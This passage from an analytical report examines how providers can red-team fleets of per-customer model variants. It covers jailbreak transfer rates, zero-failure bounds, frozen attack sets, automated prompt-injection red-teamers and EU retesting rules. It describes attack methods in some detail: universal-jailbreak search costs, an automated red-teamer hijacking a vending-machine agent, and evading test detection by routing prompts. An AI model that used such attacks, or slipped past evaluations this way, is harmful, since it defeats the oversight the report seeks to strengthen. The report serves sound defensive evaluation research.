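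Chang and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation in how often their models broke to the pretraining run, 19% to the post-training seed, and the rest to the data recipe. Among models with the same recipe, the correlation due to a shared pretraining run is therefore $32/(32+19)$, or about 0.63. At that correlation, testing ten copies post-trained from one base model gives about as much information about the recipe's average as testing 1.5 independent models. Ten copies from one pretraining run are clearly a poor substitute for models from ten separate runs, although the two percentages are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 16% to 59% for the first.

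The effective number measures how precisely a sample estimates an average beyond the group that shares the common cause. It does not measure how many instances a jailbreak works on or how much protection the variation offers. Kaur also warns against putting an effective number into the exact formula for an upper bound, because that formula requires a real count of independent tests.

The 299 clean results above are still useful when the effective number is low. If a provider picks 299 instances at random from its whole fleet, the 1% bound holds for that fleet however alike the instances are. The bound fails if all 299 come from one part of the fleet, such as customers whose variants share one of ten base models. It also does not extend to the provider's next base model.

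### Diversity makes testing more expensive

The less jailbreaks transfer between instances, the less we can learn about the others by testing one. Chang and colleagues found that, across jailbreak prompts, the success rates on two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984 on average. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of results that the other can predict, so testing one model left only about 3% of the variation in the second unexplained. For two models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, which left 34% unexplained.

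Suppose, as an idealised case, that a provider divides 1,000 customers into equal groups. Attacks transfer perfectly within a group and never between groups, and testing one instance thoroughly costs $20,000.

| Groups | Customers exposed by an attack developed on one account | Cost of testing every group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 100 | 10 | $2 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | $20 million |

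Each tenfold reduction in an attack's reach makes testing ten times as expensive. The provider could test only a sample, but with 1,000 separate variants a 1% bound would still take about 260 clean tests and $5.2 million. (The number is below 299 because the sample is a large part of the fleet.)

Real fleets will fall between these cases, with some weaknesses common to all variants and others present in only a few. Testing almost any instance can reveal a common weakness, so the weaknesses that would do the most damage across a fleet also take the fewest tests to find. Rare weaknesses expose fewer customers but take many tests to find. This pattern is much better for a provider mainly worried about hijackers than for one worried about misusers, who need only one vulnerable instance.

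### The average and the weakest instance

A low average failure rate can hide a few very weak instances. If a provider with 100,000 customers, each with their own instance, tests 299 random instances and finds no failures, as many as 1,000 instances could still be vulnerable under the 1% bound. To rule out even one vulnerable instance, the provider would have to test every instance. If exactly one of a provider's 1,000 instances is vulnerable and it tests 299 at random, there is a 70% chance that it misses the vulnerable one.

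In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI compared four commercial models by combining 67 known techniques into jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. An average over the four models would matter little to an attacker, who can choose Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, therefore argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can access.

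Variants of one model would probably differ less than products from four companies, but someone intent on misuse who has several accounts could still look for the weakest variant.

Attackers also choose their attacks, so a random sample would badly underestimate the danger from someone with experience. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts on each model. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the experts' combinations (77%) were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). The random results were still a good guide to where each model was weakest, because the experts mostly exploited weak points that random search had already exposed.

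The bound from zero failures has the same limitation when the sample consists of attacks. None of the 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.3% of such combinations. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks. A skilled attacker would not search for them at random. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

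Human red-teaming comes closer to what an attacker does, but its results are harder to count. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous response, has run one trial, not 100. One such trial can still be strong evidence. If an exercise succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result, meaning no successful attack, is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. In Kaur's example, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence when an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often. If the exercise instead succeeds on 85% of acceptable models and still on 90% of unsafe ones, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the success rates for both kinds of model.

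### Instances that keep changing

Earlier results may no longer hold after a model is updated. Gray Swan's public prompt-injection contest ran six times between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A provider that updated its models every three months and repeated the $6 million exercise each time would spend about $24 million a year.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming even if the data stay the same. They cite runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that each took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip. Hugging Face assumes $1.50 an hour for a weaker chip and $2.50 for a stronger one. At prices in that range, a run would cost $22,500 to $37,500, not much more than the exercise by Zhang and colleagues. Testing a small model by hand can therefore cost nearly as much as pretraining it, and far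 more than training an adapter for it.

Each round of further training produces a new set of weights. Hugging Face gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 research models released with 154 intermediate versions each, or 2,464 in total. Hugging Face also cites a warning by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating so many versions can cost more than pretraining them. If each customer's model kept learning from its own conversations, a provider with only 16 customers would face a similar number of versions.

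Memory can change an instance without any training. An assistant that stores notes about its user adds them to later inputs, much as an operator adds a system prompt. Park and colleagues found that changing the system prompt can make a weak attack much stronger. Stored notes might have the same effect, but the researchers did not test memory.

A provider could sample such a fleet over time as well as across customers. With 299 tests, each on a random customer in a random week of the year, it could put the same 1% bound on the share of customer-weeks in which an instance was vulnerable. This would cost no more than testing 299 instances once, but the provider would not have the full bound until the end of the year, and the bound would cover only past weeks. Outside evaluators need a fixed version of the model if others are to check their results. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend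 that evaluators keep access to the model they tested even after the developer has replaced it.

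## Reusing test results across instances

At $20,000 per instance, fully testing 1,000 variants would cost a provider $20 million. The provider can spend far less by reusing attacks that worked before, a program that has learned to attack, or the results for an instance that closely resembles the new one. These methods all rely on weaknesses carrying over from tested instances to untested ones, so they tend to miss a weakness that only one instance has.

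### A fixed set of attacks

A list of prompts is the cheapest thing to reuse. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, describes a set of 3,867 basic prompts and 7,300 attack variants. The set's developers froze it before testing, so every model received the same 11,167 cases. At the price per call given earlier for Claude Haiku 4.5, generating one response to each case would cost about $15, excluding judging. The developers did not check the automated judge's labels against human ones.

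A frozen set of attacks is useful only if they work on models that weren't used to build it. To find such attacks, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran four attack methods on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests. They scored each resulting prompt by how many of the four models it broke and kept the best 500. Selecting prompts this way raised the average success rate on ten other models to 81.8%, from 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool.

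In a wider test, the prompts succeeded more often on ten of 13 held-out models (models not used to build the set) than they did on average across the four development models. This is surprising, because attacks selected on one group of models usually do worse on another. Llama 2 7B, one of the four development models, may partly explain the result, because it refuses unusually often and so lowers their average. But the prompts also succeeded more than 60% of the time on all 13 held-out models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

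The prompts did much worse on a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defence that changes a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful responses. Only 7% of them worked on that model, which was not among the 13. The model may be robust in general, or it may be vulnerable to attacks that the set doesn't contain. Testing with a fixed set of prompts can't show which is true, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their benchmark does not replace red-teaming.

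The most successful prompts are also not the best ones for comparing instances, because models' scores will be close together if nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. With the 500 most successful prompts, 71% of model pairs had scores whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. A set that spread its prompts evenly over the 200 requests had a lower success rate, 73.3%, but raised that share to 84%. Variants of one model would probably be harder to tell apart than these ten models.

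Developers can train their models on a published set, which makes it less informative over time. The remedy is to build a new one. When the researchers built one without any of the original 500 prompts, only about four of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed order in the ranking. Building a set takes a lot of computation, though. For one attack method, even half of the usual search would have taken more than a week on an A100 chip, so the researchers shortened it further. The computation needed to build a set is the same whether the provider then tests ten instances or 10,000.

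### Red-teamers that adapt to the target

An automated red-teamer writes new attacks for each target, so it can find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In tests on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which were not part of its training, its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 substantially more often than the human competitors' attacks had.

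GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulation, then used them on the real system and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This is a single deployment, but it shows that attacks developed on a simulation can work on the real system.

The attacks were less reusable than the red-teamer. An early version of the red-teamer trained against nine models, and the researchers replayed the attacks it found on each model against the other eight. Some transferred poorly because the red-teamer had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. A provider that stored only the successful attacks would lose this ability to adapt to each model.

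GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so this is weak evidence about other attackers. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller red-teamer, with 4 billion parameters, against two GPT-5.6 models. Within ten attempts, it hijacked GPT-5.6-Luna in 93.8% of test cases and GPT-5.6-Terra in 45.0%. The two studies used different tasks and possibly different versions of GPT-5.6, so their figures are not directly comparable. Together, though, they suggest that a model can resist the red-teamer it was trained with and still be vulnerable to another.

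Yin and colleagues then used the red-teamer trained on Terra against six models it had never attacked, with no further training:

| Target | Success in one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with a prompt-injection defence | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
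| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before any training, the red-teamer had never succeeded against five of the six models and had succeeded in 0.2% of cases against Muse Spark. What it learned on other models therefore helped against all six. But some of the tasks were not new to it, because it had trained on software tasks from the same benchmark. Within ten attempts, it did best on software tasks against four of the six models. Against GPT-6-Luna, for example, it succeeded in 80% of the software cases but only 15% of the shopping cases.

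A reused red-teamer can miss more than half of the cases it could break after further training against the target model. Against Muse Spark 1.2, a red-teamer trained on Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 35.5% of cases, and further training against that model raised this to 82.3%. The adapted version also succeeded in 73.9% of cases on the next release, Muse Spark 1.3, compared with 22.0% for the version trained on Terra. It may therefore be enough to adapt a red-teamer to one member of a model family and reuse it on the rest.

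Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, give a better idea of the savings. They trained a small network to choose which harmful request and which jailbreak tactic an attacking model should combine. After training it against either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 70B, they used it on the other without retraining. One version of the network tried a wide range of combinations, and the other concentrated on those that had worked.

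| Trained on | Used on | Version | Attack success | Success when trained on the same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Wide-ranging | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Concentrated | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Wide-ranging | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Concentrated | 25.4% | 45.0% |

The transferred networks were 56% to 119% as successful as networks trained on the target itself. They also did better than random combinations, which succeeded 25.2% of the time on Mistral and 8.8% on Llama. The comparison with networks trained on the target somewhat favours the transferred networks, because the figures in the last column include early attempts, when the network had learned little. This may be why one transferred network did better than a network trained on the target itself.

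Each training run took 70 to 120 GPU hours, or roughly $100 to $300 at the chip prices given earlier. Running the attacking model, the target and the judge took most of that time, and a test with a reused network still has to run all three. Reuse mainly avoids the attempts wasted while the network is learning.

### Small models that predict the result

A tester can also run a prompt on a small, cheap model to predict whether the prompt would jailbreak a large one. Cai and colleagues built a filter that works this way. A model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 draft responses to each prompt, and a safety classifier checks them. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the drafts, the filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model.

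Even a few unsafe drafts from the small model suggest a jailbreak, because ordinary prompts almost never led it to write anything unsafe. The filter missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same classifier used on the prompt alone, and both accepted 98% of ordinary prompts. The check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while generating and checking a full response took more than five minutes for one of the large models.

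The average includes a 57% reduction for suffixes found by a search program and a reduction of less than 8% for AutoDAN, which produces more readable prompts. Small models may also fail to understand encoded requests, which would make the drafts look harmless. A tester who used a small model to choose prompts for 1,000 variants would then leave those attacks out of every test.

Using one small model for the whole fleet also reintroduces the monoculture problem, because an attack that gets past the filter on one instance gets past it on all of them. Cai and colleagues argue that the small model would be hard to fool because it divides text into tokens differently from the large one. But Nasr and colleagues showed that many defences that had looked strong failed against attacks designed for them.

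### Checking whether a new instance resembles a tested one

A provider could also skip the full test when a new instance closely resembles one already tested. If it has the weights, it can compare how the two models represent harmless prompts, as Angell and colleagues did. None of their highly similar pairs showed weak transfer, so high similarity is a promising reason to rely on an earlier result. However, they compared models from different families and of different sizes, and the same scores might not identify one unsafe adapter among 1,000.

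Someone who can only send prompts can compare responses instead. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) asks whether two services give the same distribution of answers. Because language models choose words at random, the tester cannot simply check whether two answers match. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the test measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then compares similarity within each service with similarity between the two:

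$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathrm{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathrm{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathrm{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from one service, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the other, and $k$ is the similarity of a pair. MMD stands for "maximum mean discrepancy". Suppose that, for both services, two answers from the same service match at 60% of positions on average, while answers from different services match at 50%. The result is $0.6+0.6-2\times0.5=0.2$. If the services were identical, it would be zero apart from chance variation.

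*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that such tests need too many queries. It proposes taking one answer from the service for each prompt and ranking it against about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the service runs the same model as the copy, every rank is equally likely. The paper also warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the model it claims to be running. Outside testers therefore need prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

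Other tests use token probabilities, which some services return with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. This helps an outside evaluator check whether a provider has changed a model since the last test. It is much less useful for comparing per-user variants, which differ by design. A test this sensitive would flag every variant, so it would not save the provider any testing.

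A difference in behaviour does not necessarily mean a difference in safety. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether a model's parameters have changed, which leaves open whether the change matters. A variant might write in a different style but refuse the same requests. Or it might answer ordinary questions as before but have lost its resistance to jailbreaks, as happened when Meade and colleagues trained a model to imitate Llama 2.

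A short safety test measures the right thing, but its result can depend on the prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a version of Llama 8B fine-tuned on mathematics problems. It gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one safety benchmark but more on another. A provider would have passed this variant if it had used the first benchmark, but sent it for a full test if it had used the second.

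Sampling too few responses can also make instances look alike. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, a setup it describes as close to common practice. All the models received strong safety scores, and several never failed on a large majority of the prompts. Some intermittent failures remained, and a persistent misuser would look for them.

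### A worked example

Suppose a provider has fully tested a reference model and wants to know which of its 1,000 variants also need a full test. It runs a short check on each variant, collecting one response to each of 100 plainly harmful requests. Simple Safety Tests, a benchmark that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes as a quick check for obvious failures, has the same number of requests.

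The reference model complies with 2% of such requests, and so do 980 of the variants. The other 20 are outliers with a serious weakness. The provider flags every variant that complies with at least five of the 100 requests. By chance, an ordinary variant does so with probability

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{100}{i}\,0.02^i\,0.98^{100-i}\approx 5.1\%$$

so about 50 of the 980 ordinary variants will need a full test for nothing. How many outliers the check finds depends on how clearly their weakness shows up in plain requests. The table assumes $20,000 for each full test, including one of the reference model.

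| Share of plain requests that outliers answer | Outliers found | Outliers missed | Full tests of variants | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5 | 0.5 | 69 | $1.4 million |
| 5% | 11.3 | 8.7 | 61 | $1.2 million |
| 2%, like the others | 1.0 | 19.0 | 51 | $1.0 million |

All three cases cost far less than the $20 million for testing everything. The check itself costs only about $130 before judging, for 100,000 responses at the Haiku price. But the last row is the cheapest only because the check contains no jailbreaks, so it misses nearly all the outliers, whose weakness appears only under jailbreaks.

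Adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix this. The largest benchmark in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* has 21,318 prompts and would cost about $28 per variant, still far less than a full test. Running it would help distinguish a variant that answers 5% of plain requests from one that answers 2%. But the provider would have to add jailbreaks that work on the outliers in the last row to find them, and a fixed set of old attacks may not contain any.

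Testing every variant is justified if missing an outlier would cost the provider more than finding one. In the first row, fully testing the remaining 931 variants would cost $18.6 million and find about half an outlier on average, or roughly $39 million per outlier. In the last row, the cost would be about $1 million per outlier. These figures also assume that the full test never misses an outlier.

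A missed outlier matters most if the provider is worried about misusers, who need only one weak variant. The harm is also greater if the outliers share a cause, such as a batch of adapters trained on the same bad data, because one attack may then work on all of them.

A provider can guard against a bad check by fully testing some of the variants that pass it. In the last row, 19 of the 949 variants that pass are outliers. Fully testing 60 of the 949 at random would cost $1.2 million and have a 71% chance of finding at least one outlier. If it did, the provider would know to replace the check but would still have to find the other outliers.

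### Rules on retesting

Two European texts from July 2025 also distinguish changes that need a new assessment from those that don't. One is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. It allows developers of the most advanced models to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already assessed. For example, they don't have to bring in independent outside evaluators.

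A new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk, and the developer knows of no other difference that could increase the risk. These conditions resemble the short check in the example and can fail in the same way. Variants of one model usually have much the same abilities, so they could all pass a benchmark of dangerous abilities even if some are much easier to jailbreak. The condition about other differences would cover weaker safeguards only if the developer knew about them.

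Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, that threshold would be about 5,000 hours on an A100 chip. Training an adapter normally takes a tiny fraction of this, so 1,000 customers could each fine-tune the model without any of them reaching the threshold.

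A threshold based on computation is easy to apply and spares small companies duties they could not meet. But it does not reliably show which per-user variants need testing, because small changes can greatly affect how well jailbreaks work. Even a new system prompt, which takes no training, made some attacks far more successful in tests by Park and colleagues.
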